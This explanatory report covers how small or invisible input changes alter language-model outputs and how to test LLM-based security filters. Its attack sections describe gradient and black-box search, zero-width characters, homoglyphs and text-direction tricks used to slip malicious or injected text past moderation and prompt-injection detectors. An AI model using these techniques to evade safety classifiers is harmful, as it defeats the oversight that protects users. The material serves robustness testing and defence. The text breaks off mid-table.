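# Small input changes that alter language model behaviour, and how to test the security tools built on these models

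## How a language model reads text, and what counts as a small change

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and so do a growing number of security products, including filters that check what users type into a chatbot and scanners that look for weaknesses in source code. An LLM can give a different answer when its input changes in a way that a person would not see or would ignore. This may make a chatbot's reply worse, and it can let an attack through a security product.

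### From characters to an answer

The sentence "tiktoken is great!" has 18 characters, counting the spaces. A computer stores each one as a number from Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems its own number, or code point. In the standard's base-16 notation, the letter "t" is U+0074 and the exclamation mark is U+0021. Unicode has room for 1.1 million code points, according to the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, and more than 150,000 of them have a character so far. The font determines how a code point looks on the screen, so two different code points can look identical, and some are invisible.

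Before an LLM processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the code points into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The example sentence, "tiktoken is great!", comes from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, where OpenAI's tokenizer splits it into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". (The spaces belong to the tokens that follow them.) Each token has a number in a fixed list, and the model receives only these numbers, here 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0. Different models use different lists, so their tokenizers can split the same sentence differently.

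The list of tokens is commonly built with byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare strings stay split into several. The documentation for OpenAI's tokenizer, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, describes the conversion as reversible and lossless. Such a tokenizer therefore keeps invisible characters, and each one reaches the model as one or more extra tokens unless an earlier step removes it.

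Each token number selects a vector, a long row of numbers that the model learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. As a result, "great" has a different vector after "is" than after "not". The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its list, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

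### From probabilities to a verdict

A security tool has to decide something, so its developers usually train the model to begin its answer with one of two words. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built a moderation model at Meta whose answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. The tool can take its score straight from the probability of that first token. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), trained its models to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a message violates a policy. In the team's experiments the score was

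score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

which leaves out whatever probability the model gives to all other tokens. The general formula has two further settings, a temperature that stretches or compresses the score and a constant that pulls it towards one half.

The verdict then depends on a threshold. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.31. The score is 0.67, and with a threshold of 0.5 the tool flags the message. If someone changes one character and the probabilities become 0.44 and 0.48, the score falls to 0.48 and the message passes. A fall of the same size from 0.99 to 0.80 would have left the message flagged. Whether the verdict changes therefore depends on both how far the score moves and how close it was to the threshold.

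A threshold of 0.5 is a convention. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector architecture five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that worked best on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean "attack" in one copy of the detector and "harmless" in another that differs only in its seed. The ShieldGemma team prefers tools that output a probability to tools that output only a label, partly because thresholds need adjusting.

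### What "small" means

The study of such changes began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label, and called the results adversarial examples. They made a network label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" with changes that a viewer could hardly detect. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got half of them right, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that many tiny changes add up. If a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds the results, then moving every pixel by ε, up or down to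 match the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. Their demonstration used an ε of 0.007, roughly the last bit of an 8-bit image. With that ε, an average weight of 0.01 and 100,000 pixel values, the sum moves by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

For images, "small" has a natural meaning: the distance between the original x and the altered version x̃. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still states the problem in those terms. Text has no such distance, because a pixel can change from 0.500 to 0.507 but an "a" can't move slightly towards "b". Brucker, in *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, treats this as the central difficulty of the field, since text is discrete and changing a single character or word can affect readability, grammar or meaning. Code points don't provide a useful scale either, because the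 Latin "a" (U+0061) is next to "b" but far from the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), which looks identical in most fonts. Counting edits also fails, because changing one letter turns "the transfer is not approved" into "the transfer is now approved", which reverses the meaning.

In this report, a perturbation is a change to an input that counts as small because it preserves the text's meaning or the program's behaviour. Researchers use three standards of smallness, which are easy to confuse.

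The strictest standard for a small change is that it is invisible on the screen. Adding a character that has no visible form meets this standard, as does replacing a letter with a look-alike that the font draws identically. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks of this type imperceptible. A tester can check for invisibility automatically by displaying both versions and comparing the images, but the result holds only for the font and program used.

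A looser standard allows changes that a reader can see but passes over, such as a typo, a doubled space or a slightly odd letter, so applying it requires human judgement. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) selected look-alike characters (homoglyphs) for exam questions. It rejected many candidates because popular LLMs recognised the substitute and read it as the original, and some because they looked too strange to a human. It kept the characters that people could read easily and the models could not identify, including a variant of the digit 7. The choice of substitute evidently matters a good deal, so a test with one look-alike alphabet is weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

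Under the remaining standard, a change is small if it preserves the meaning of the text or the behaviour of the program, however different the result looks. In prose, replacing a word with a synonym meets this standard. In code, renaming every variable in a file can alter hundreds of characters without changing what the program does. Whether two texts mean the same thing is a matter of judgement, so researchers rely on human raters or automatic similarity scores. Program behaviour is more definite, but passing tests show only that two programs agree on the inputs tested.

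A change that meets a stricter standard does not always meet the looser ones. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which studies how GPT models handle source code, includes a text-direction trick in which the file holds a reversed string but the screen shows the code in its normal order. In live code, as opposed to a comment, this change may alter the program. The field's terms are also confusing. For example, Brucker uses "imperceptible" for an attack that replaces words with synonyms, which any reader can see. From here on, an imperceptible change is one that cannot be seen on the screen.

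Small changes also differ in intent. An accidental change is unintended, such as a typo or a stray character picked up with copied text. An adversarial change is chosen because it makes the model give the answer somebody wants. The same edit can be either, but accidents are a sample of what people happen to do, while an attacker may try a thousand edits and keep the most damaging. The difference in effect can be large. In the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the model classified half of the digits correctly under heavy noise, but none after changes found by search. Testing a tool on ordinary typos therefore does not show that it can withstand an attacker.

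### What the security tools take in and give out

An LLM-based security tool uses a language model to make a security decision. The simplest kind is the prompt-injection detector. Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make the model follow it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or operator. The text can be in the user's message or in a web page that the model has to summarise. In the set-up that Shire and Kim study, the detector receives one string, returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and keeps no memory between requests. If the verdict is "injection", the main model never receives the text. Many detectors are small language models with a classification layer on top, which outputs a score instead of a word.

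Content moderation tools take in more. Llama Guard receives a set of written guidelines, the conversation, and an instruction that specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's. It outputs a one-word verdict and, for unsafe content, the numbers of the categories it violates. ShieldGemma answers one policy question at a time, and the overall verdict uses the highest score across all types of harm. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that writes out a category and a numeric risk score. One of its categories covers prompt injection, so moderation and injection detection overlap. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) instead scores a message by comparing how probable its text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", though it treats predicting a verdict word as the standard approach.

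Email screening tools receive a message, often with its sender details, links and attachments, and classify it as legitimate mail, spam or phishing (an attempt to trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money). Some also give a written reason. A vulnerability detector receives source code, anything from one function to a whole project, and reports whether it contains a security flaw, perhaps with the type and the line. Code review tools usually receive a proposed change with some of the surrounding code, and return comments in prose. These comments are the hardest output to score. After a small input change, they may still mention a flaw but now call it minor, and testers must decide beforehand whether to count that change in the answer.

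### Counting the errors

Such a tool can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a threat it misses, and a false positive is a harmless input it flags. Studying perturbations also requires comparing the verdict on each input with the verdict on its altered version. A flip is a change of verdict between the two. The counts below are invented and assume a test with 100 threats and 900 harmless inputs.

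| Input | Flagged before and after | Flagged before, passed after | Passed before, flagged after | Passed before and after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 63 | 27 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 15 | 3 | 9 | 873 | 900 |

Before the change the tool caught 90 threats and missed 10, a false-negative rate of 10%. It flagged 18 harmless inputs out of 900, a false-positive rate of 2%. After the change it misses 35 threats and flags 24 harmless inputs. There are 41 flips among the 1,000 inputs, or 4.1%, which sounds tolerable. But 27 of the 90 threats that the tool had caught now get through. That share, 30%, is the attack success rate, and the overall flip rate conceals it because harmless inputs dominate the test. (Some flips may have nothing to do with the change, since a model can give different verdicts on the identical input from one run to the next.)

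Studies define attack success differently. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as harmless, even if the detector would also have missed the unaltered version. Other studies count an attack only if the main model then does what the attacker wanted. An attack that evades the detector can still fail to affect the main model in this way, so these figures are not comparable.

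Even a low false-positive rate can make most of a detector's alerts false if attacks are rare. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors that screen the material an AI agent receives from its tools, such as files and emails, and nearly all of this material is harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 tool outputs contain an injection, and that a detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are real. False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of tasks will have at least one. The study therefore reports how many attacks each detector catches at a threshold that allows only 1% false positives, as well as at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the 1% results favour the detectors, because they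 chose that threshold using the same harmless inputs they used for the evaluation.

### What an attacker may know

The attack success rate depends partly on what the attacker has access to. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate which changes would most increase the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for images with one calculation per image, moving every pixel's value up or down by a fixed amount, whichever direction increased the error. A simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. An attacker can't apply this method directly to text, because the calculated change rarely corresponds to an actual character, but the calculation can still guide the search for changes that work.

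Other attackers can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If the tool returns its score, they can see whether each edit brings them closer to the threshold, as in the synonym attack that Brucker describes. A tool that returns only "blocked" or "passed" provides less information per attempt. An attacker with no access to the tool may use a similar model instead and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the tool. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They altered the images so that all of them fooled one small network, and 20.3% of them also fooled a second network with a different number of units. Stronger random noise did not fool the second network at all. Shire and Kim assume a weaker attacker than any of these, who draws from a fixed set of attacks and gets no feedback, so their detection figures do not measure how well the detectors would work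 against an attacker who adapts.

In practice, an attacker's access to the model depends on how the operator obtained the tool. Meta and Google have published the weights of their moderation models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, so if an operator deploys either one unchanged, attackers can have a complete copy. If the operator trains the model further on private data, attackers no longer have an exact copy, but they can still have a very similar model.

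## Why a small change can alter the output, and how attackers find one

An edit that a reader would ignore changes the tokens an LLM receives. The new tokens change the model's internal vectors, which determine the score that the tool compares with its threshold. If the model writes a longer answer, one different token near the start can also change everything that follows.

### A changed character changes the tokens

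A misspelled word usually has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces that often have little to do with its meaning. This can also happen to a correctly spelled word. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "unhappiness", which the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, may split into "unh", "app" and "iness".

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how character errors affect five families of tokenizers. When they replaced a tenth of the characters in a text at random, each replacement altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. A text also has several times as many characters as words, so at equal rates of corruption, character noise altered 4 to 10 times as many tokens in total as word deletion.

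How badly a typo breaks up a word depends on the tokenizer. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, while those that use smaller pieces split the altered text more consistently. Tao and colleagues trained a model that reads one character at a time, so that a wrong character changes exactly one token. With 10% of the characters replaced, it kept 70% of its performance at judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, while three models with ordinary tokenizers and the same training kept 49 to 55%. The study also tested nine finished sentence-comparison models, and those that shared a tokenizer reacted to character noise much more similarly than the group as a whole. A tester therefore can't assume that two products with different tokenizers will react to typos in the same way.

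A model's output can change even when the spelling of its input does not. A tokenizer normally splits a given string in one fixed way, but its vocabulary usually contains other tokens that spell the same string. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, gave a Llama model with about one billion parameters randomly chosen alternative splits, and its accuracy fell by 29.8%. The characters were identical, so the unfamiliar splits alone caused the drop.

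The effect of an edit also depends on its type, not just on how many tokens it alters. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that altered the same number of tokens, word edits moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as character edits. Deleting a word removes its meaning, whereas the fragments of a misspelled word still carry some meaning.

### The internal vectors move

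Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived a limit on how much a movement of the vectors can change the output. Let h₀ be the vector that a given layer computes for the original prompt, and h₁ the vector for a reworded prompt with the same meaning. Their difference, Δh = h₁ − h₀, is the displacement. Let p be the probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct answer. Then, approximately,

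|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖.

The left side is the size of the change in the natural logarithm of p between the two prompts. On the right, ∇ log p is the gradient at h₀, which lists how fast log p changes as each number in the vector changes. The double bars mean the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula means that log p can change by at most its steepness at h₀ times the distance the vector moves.

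The derivation starts with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats log p as linear near h₀. Δ log p is then roughly the sum, over all coordinates, of the slope times the movement in that coordinate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this sum to the length of the gradient times the length of the displacement. The sum reaches this limit only if the displacement points exactly along or against the gradient. A displacement at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect, however long it is.

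Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They drew 500 examples from each of five datasets, four of multiple-choice questions and one of open-ended instructions, and combined them with 12 prompt templates that ask for the same thing in different words or layouts. In Llama3.2-3B, on the ARC Challenge dataset, ‖Δh‖ grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank from layer to layer, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit on the change in output rose.

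Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose first three stages moved images of the same class closer together, and conclude that LLMs disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them. A difference in scaling weakens this comparison. They scaled the image vectors to length one before measuring distances, which limits any distance to 2, so the LLM distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth in LLM distances may therefore reflect vectors getting longer in later layers.

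Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found a different pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they added a tiny random disturbance to one token's vector, the disturbance grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, which supports the straight-slope approximation for tiny movements. A reworded prompt moves the vectors much further, so the terms that Liu and Chu's formula leaves out may matter there, a limitation Liu and Chu acknowledge.

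Their most direct evidence comes from an intervention they call activation steering. They ran the model on two equivalent prompts, A and B, replaced A's vector at a chosen layer with B's, and let the model finish. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average |Δ log p| between equivalent prompts was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 between the two probabilities of the correct answer. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. Replacing the vector reduced sensitivity in all 11 models, and later replacements reduced it more.

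The displacement therefore contributes to the sensitivity, but some reduction was bound to occur because a late replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ. The difference also did not reach zero. Replacing the vectors at every position in the prompt would have made the rest of the computation identical, so some information from prompt A must have reached the output through positions that the formula ignores.

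Liu and Chu also found that, in most cases, typos moved the vectors furthest, formatting slips such as an extra space came next, and paraphrases that replaced the same number of words moved them least. This fits the tokenizer's role, since a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. This does not mean that typos always cause the most errors. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found no type of perturbation that was consistently harder than the others, whereas *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes had the largest impact.

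An upper bound also cannot predict that a particular answer will change. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound had more answers that changed between correct and incorrect, but each family had only two or three models, which is weak evidence for a trend. The largest model tested had about 4 billion parameters. Larger models are sensitive too. Tao and colleagues measured shifts in the output probabilities of models with up to 72 billion parameters, and *Brittlebench* reports that commercial frontier models lost about as much performance as models with published weights. Neither study tested Liu and Chu's explanation in those models.

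### A verdict near the threshold flips

Suppose a filter flags a message when the probability of "unsafe" is above 0.5. The effect of an edit is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of exactly 0. The filter gives a malicious message log-odds of +0.4, a probability of about 0.60. Liu and Chu's derivation works equally well here, with the gradient of the log-odds in place of the gradient of log p. If that gradient has a length of 0.05 and an edit displaces the vector by 10, the log-odds can move by up to

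0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

The edited message can end up anywhere between −0.1 and +0.9, which means a probability between about 0.48 and 0.71. Since part of that range is below zero, the filter may let the message pass. To get there, the edit has to achieve at least 80% of the largest possible shift, in the downward direction. If the message had started at +3, a probability of 0.95, the same edit could not have brought it below +2.5, and the filter would still have flagged it. (These numbers are invented, and the limit is as approximate as the formula behind it.)

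If the tool uses a different threshold, a message's exposure depends on its distance from that threshold. The highest threshold Shire and Kim obtained, 0.904, corresponds to log-odds of about +2.2. With that threshold, a message at +2.5 is even more exposed than the message at +0.4 was with a threshold of 0.5.

*FragileFlow* (2026) proves that when a tool chooses among several labels and no label's score moves by more than ε, the gap between the leading label and the runner-up shrinks by at most 2ε. This is because the leader can lose at most ε and the runner-up can gain at most ε. If the gap was wider than 2ε, the label therefore stays the same. In practice, nobody knows ε for edits they have not yet tried.

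Rounding errors can also cause flips, and they provide some of the evidence on how flips are distributed. Servers process several requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured how this affects text classifiers when the input stays identical. The label changed for 30.6% of the texts whose two leading labels were less than 0.01 apart in probability, but for only 0.18% of those at least 0.25 apart. In all 375 changes, the gap was at most twice the movement in probability. This follows from arithmetic, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out for a similar rule in image classification. The more informative finding is that only 56.5% of the texts that met this condition changed their label, because a flip also depends on the direction in which the probabilities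 move.

Verdicts also flip more often when a model has more labels to choose from. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, 6.2 to 7.8% of verdicts changed when classifiers chose among five labels, compared with about 3.1% when they chose between two, even though the scores moved only half as much with five labels. Spreading the probability over more labels tends to bring the top two closer together, so a smaller shift can change the verdict. The same should apply to moderation tools that sort messages into many categories.

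Changes to the text itself follow a similar pattern. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on questions with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage changed the margin m₀, the lead of "yes" over "no", to roughly a × m₀ + b, where a and b are fixed. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.5, for example, a margin of +0.4 becomes −0.14 and the answer flips, while any margin above about +0.56 stays positive. Most of the measured flips occurred at small margins. An attacker who finds a passage with a strongly negative b can therefore reuse it on many borderline messages.

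### In a longer answer, one token changes the rest

Some tools, such as code reviewers, write hundreds of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the simplest setting, the software always picks the most probable token. That choice changes only if another token's score rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives this condition exactly. A long answer has many points where this can happen.

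*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that rounding differences changed the leading token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%) in a small Qwen model. All 62 changes fell among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens were closest. If each step of a 500-token answer had an independent 0.19% chance of a change, about 61% of answers would contain at least one. The steps are not independent, but the calculation shows why two long answers to the same prompt can easily differ in wording even when each step is very stable.

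Jaca and colleagues added tiny random noise to the vectors of a prompt and had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write its answer, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the two answers began identically. During this stretch the disturbance was detectable only in the internal vectors, where it sometimes shrank. At some step it changed which token was most probable. Each run then continued from its own wording, and the texts quickly separated. When the researchers restricted how far back the model could look, medium-sized windows often prevented the separation, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of range while the answers were still identical. The study tested one small model and added the noise to the vectors instead of the text.

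*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes an experiment on real text in which adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt led to very different documents. Such experiments need a control that runs the identical prompt twice, because software that picks tokens partly at random produces different documents from the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* included this control and found no changes between identical runs.

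Two code reviews may share hardly a sentence and still report the same flaw. Different wording is more likely to change the verdict if the tool writes out its reasoning first, because an early token such as "validates" instead of "ignores" becomes part of the text the verdict depends on.

### How attackers search

An attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient to choose which tokens to replace. A message of 100 tokens and a list of 50,000 tokens allow about 5 million single-token replacements, too many to try one by one. With one gradient calculation, the attacker can roughly estimate the effect of every replacement by multiplying the gradient at each position by the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. The attacker then runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the most effective one. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this approach,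 called HotFlip, for text classifiers in 2018. In 2023 Zou and colleagues extended it to chatbots with greedy coordinate gradient, which searches over many positions in a passage added to the user's request. The passages it finds usually look like gibberish, so a reader would notice them at once.

The estimate alone is a poor guide. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a HotFlip-style attack on GPT-2 that altered up to 30% of the tokens. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model finds a text less predictable. It reached 8.91 when the attack used only the top-ranked candidate at each position, little more than the 8.52 from random replacements in their main experiment. It reached 11.65 when the attack could check 100 candidates. Most of the attack's advantage over random replacement therefore came from trying candidates on the model.

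An attacker can test candidate changes without access to the model's weights. TextFooler (Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier's scores to find the words that most affect its label, then tries synonyms for them. Newer attacks use language models to rewrite the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attacker saw only the classifier's label and used it to guide the next attempt. The more elaborate of the paper's two methods changed the label on just under half to all of the messages that the classifier had originally caught, depending on the task and model. An earlier method that made typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases without this feedback succeeded on about 1% at most.

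Some of these successful rewrites may not be small changes. The team used a language model to judge whether each rewritten message kept its meaning, but when they inspected results from the simpler method on Llama-3-70B, they found many messages that were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original. They also found that different attacks tended to succeed on the same messages, as one would expect if those messages were already close to the threshold.

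An attacker who can't query the tool has to search for changes on a similar model and hope they transfer to the tool. They transfer to the extent that the two models rely on similar features of the input. Sultana and colleagues report that their rewritten messages also worked against models that were not used in the search. For character edits, transfer may depend on the tokenizer, because an edit that splits a word into many tokens in one model may leave it nearly whole in another. This is an inference from Tao and colleagues' study of random noise, which did not test attacks.

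### Average case and worst case

Random edits and chosen edits answer different questions about a tool. Average-case robustness is how well the tool does on edits drawn at random from some set, such as typical typos. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against the most damaging edits in the set. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the worst case as

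robustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f),

where f is the model, a is an attack from a specified set, Risk is the harm that the attack does, and "sup" stands for the highest value over the whole set. Replacing the highest value with the mean gives an average case. The worst case has no meaning without the set, and enlarging the set can only make it worse or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the vectors in the filter with log-odds of +0.4 have 1,536 entries, as in the model that Jaca and colleagues studied. In a space with so many dimensions, a random displacement is nearly at right angles to the gradient. It typically achieves only about 1/39 of the largest possible shift, since 39 is roughly the square root of 1,536. The log-odds then move by about 0.013 instead of 0.5, and the verdict stays the same. A displacement of the same length in the right direction takes the log-odds below zero and changes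 the verdict. Real edits do not move the vectors in random directions, so the actual ratio will differ, but the attacker's advantage still comes from choosing the direction.

Chan and colleagues measured this advantage in six models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. As a control, they put a random token in each position where their attack had replaced one. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, random tokens changed about 18% of the models' output, and chosen tokens changed 24 to 26%. At 30%, the gap was smaller, with random tokens changing 57 to 58% and chosen tokens 61 to 64%. The attack changed more of the output than the control did in every model at both rates. The comparison probably understates the advantage, because the attack chose the new tokens but placed them at random positions. Neither version preserved the meaning of the input, so the figures do not apply directly to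 perturbations as this report defines them.

The average effect of small input changes varies between models. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), one random set of typos lowered the accuracy of the 28 better models by 1.3 to 26 percentage points, while converting the text to lower case did no measurable harm. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* found that models remained correct across variants of a question far more often than chance would predict. Neither result measures how many inputs have at least one variant that the model gets wrong.

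Suppose a tool catches 100 threats, and a tester then tries the same 50 types of variant on each. Each type gets 2 threats past the tool, so the average miss rate is 2%. If the same 2 threats get through each time, the tool still catches the other 98 in every form. If a different pair gets through each time, every threat has a variant that works, and an attacker who can try all 50 will always succeed. A tool's complete resistance is the share of originally caught threats that it still catches in every tested variant. In this example, it could be anywhere from 98% down to 0%. Since flips concentrate near the threshold, real results will usually fall between these extremes. Complete resistance describes the worst case only for the variants tested, and an attacker with a better search may find one that the tester left out.

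## Changes that a human reader cannot see

A rendering program displays text by looking up each code point's shape, or glyph, in a font. Some code points have no glyph and instead control the layout, for instance by reversing the direction of the text. The tokenizer uses neither the font nor the layout, so an edit can change the model's input without changing what appears on the screen.

An early paper, *Bad Characters* (Boucher et al., 2021), grouped these imperceptible edits into a single class of attack. One string in the paper looks like "123" but is 100 characters long, because 97 invisible characters follow the digits. At the time, Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but it produced the Russian word for "father" when the researchers replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million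 results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none.

### The main classes

The table lists the main ways to make the displayed text differ from the stored text. It applies when no software, such as a mail program or a web-page parser, removes the characters before the model receives them.

| Class | What the reader sees | What the model receives | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
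| Zero-width characters | Nothing | Extra tokens, often in the middle of a word | Controlling how neighbouring letters join in Indic and other scripts; combining several emoji into one |
| Unicode tag characters | Nothing | An invisible counterpart of each ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark | Specifying the region in some flag emoji, such as Scotland's |
| Variation selectors | Usually nothing, sometimes a different style of the preceding character | An extra code point after that character | Choosing between two forms of a symbol, such as a plain and a coloured heart |
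| Look-alike letters | The same letter, or nearly the same | A letter from another alphabet, and so different tokens | Writing Russian, Greek and other languages |
| Direction controls | Text in its normal order | The control characters, and the text in its stored order, which may be reversed | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English |
| Fonts and page styling | Whatever text the font draws, or nothing if the styling hides it | The stored text | Typography, icons and page layout |

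All of these characters have ordinary uses, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an attack. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) points out that stripping every zero-width character would damage Indic text and many emoji.

Whether a change is visible also depends on the software and the font. If a font has no glyph for a rare character, most programs draw a box or a question mark, which a reader will notice. Look-alikes also vary from font to font, so the Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of them, one of characters that are meant to look identical and one of characters that people are likely to confuse.

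Direction controls depend less on the font. Boucher and colleagues give a procedure that lets an attacker store a string of n characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different orders, all of which look the same on the screen. A string of 20 characters has more than 500,000 such versions. The paper also covers deletion controls such as the backspace character, which can remove a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text. These are harder to use because most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the text straight to the model instead of relying on a victim to copy and paste it.

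Hidden characters can affect a model in two ways. They can disrupt how it processes the visible text, for example by splitting a word into unfamiliar tokens so that a filter no longer recognises an insult. They can also spell out a message that does not appear on the screen. Only the second method requires the model to decode the hidden characters and act on the message.

### What readers notice

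Invisible changes help an attacker only where a person looks at the text. According to *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), many visible attacks would fail when someone does. In the study, 378 adults judged short reviews of films and services. Some reviews were originals, and in others one of nine published attacks had replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had been altered, they correctly identified 52% of those words.

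The attacks often damaged the meaning as well. Participants misjudged whether a review was positive or negative for 28% of the altered reviews, compared with 11% of the originals. They also judged 87% of the least clear altered reviews to be computer-altered, but only 26% of the clearest.

The questionnaire explained at the start what computer-altered text was and asked about it each time, so participants were probably more suspicious than someone reading email. The texts were also no longer than 50 words. A more important limitation for invisible characters is that the survey tested only word replacements. Its results give attackers a reason to prefer changes that don't affect what appears on screen, but they don't measure how often people miss such changes. If an AI agent fetches a web page that no person reads, even a clumsy visible change may be enough.

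### Disturbing the visible text

Criminals used invisible characters against conventional filters before researchers studied their effect on machine learning. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts how, in late 2018, phishers put zero-width characters in the middle of malicious links to get them past Microsoft's protection for Office 365. The paper lists 24 characters that can be used this way and examines how they affect commercial text classifiers.

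Boucher and colleagues tested a wider range of edits on five open-source models and three commercial ones. Their search program could query a model without limit but had no access to its weights. It started with 32 random sets of edits, combined and modified them for up to ten rounds, and kept the most damaging result. A single edit could reduce a model's performance significantly, and three could break most of the models. In one example, the toxicity score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234", but the file stored the digits in reverse, so the French translation named account 4321.

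The models in that study predate today's LLMs. Many replaced any character outside their vocabulary with an "unknown" token, so a look-alike letter could erase a whole word. Tokenizers that work on bytes keep such characters, so the effect on current models is harder to predict from the 2021 figures.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applied the same four kinds of edit to source code in December 2024. It cited the survey of 378 people to argue that a realistic attack has to be truly invisible. It therefore used only look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's stricter list, though it did not check the results with human readers. The researchers gave three GPT models 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises and asked whether each solution matched the description supplied with it. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No", and the right answer was always "Yes".

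The researchers altered between 20% and 100% of the eligible characters in each program. All three models answered every question about the unaltered code correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 20% and 100% alteration.

| Change | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | GPT-4o, May 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction controls | 72.7 → 16.3 | 46.3 → 22.0 | 0.7 → 2.3 |
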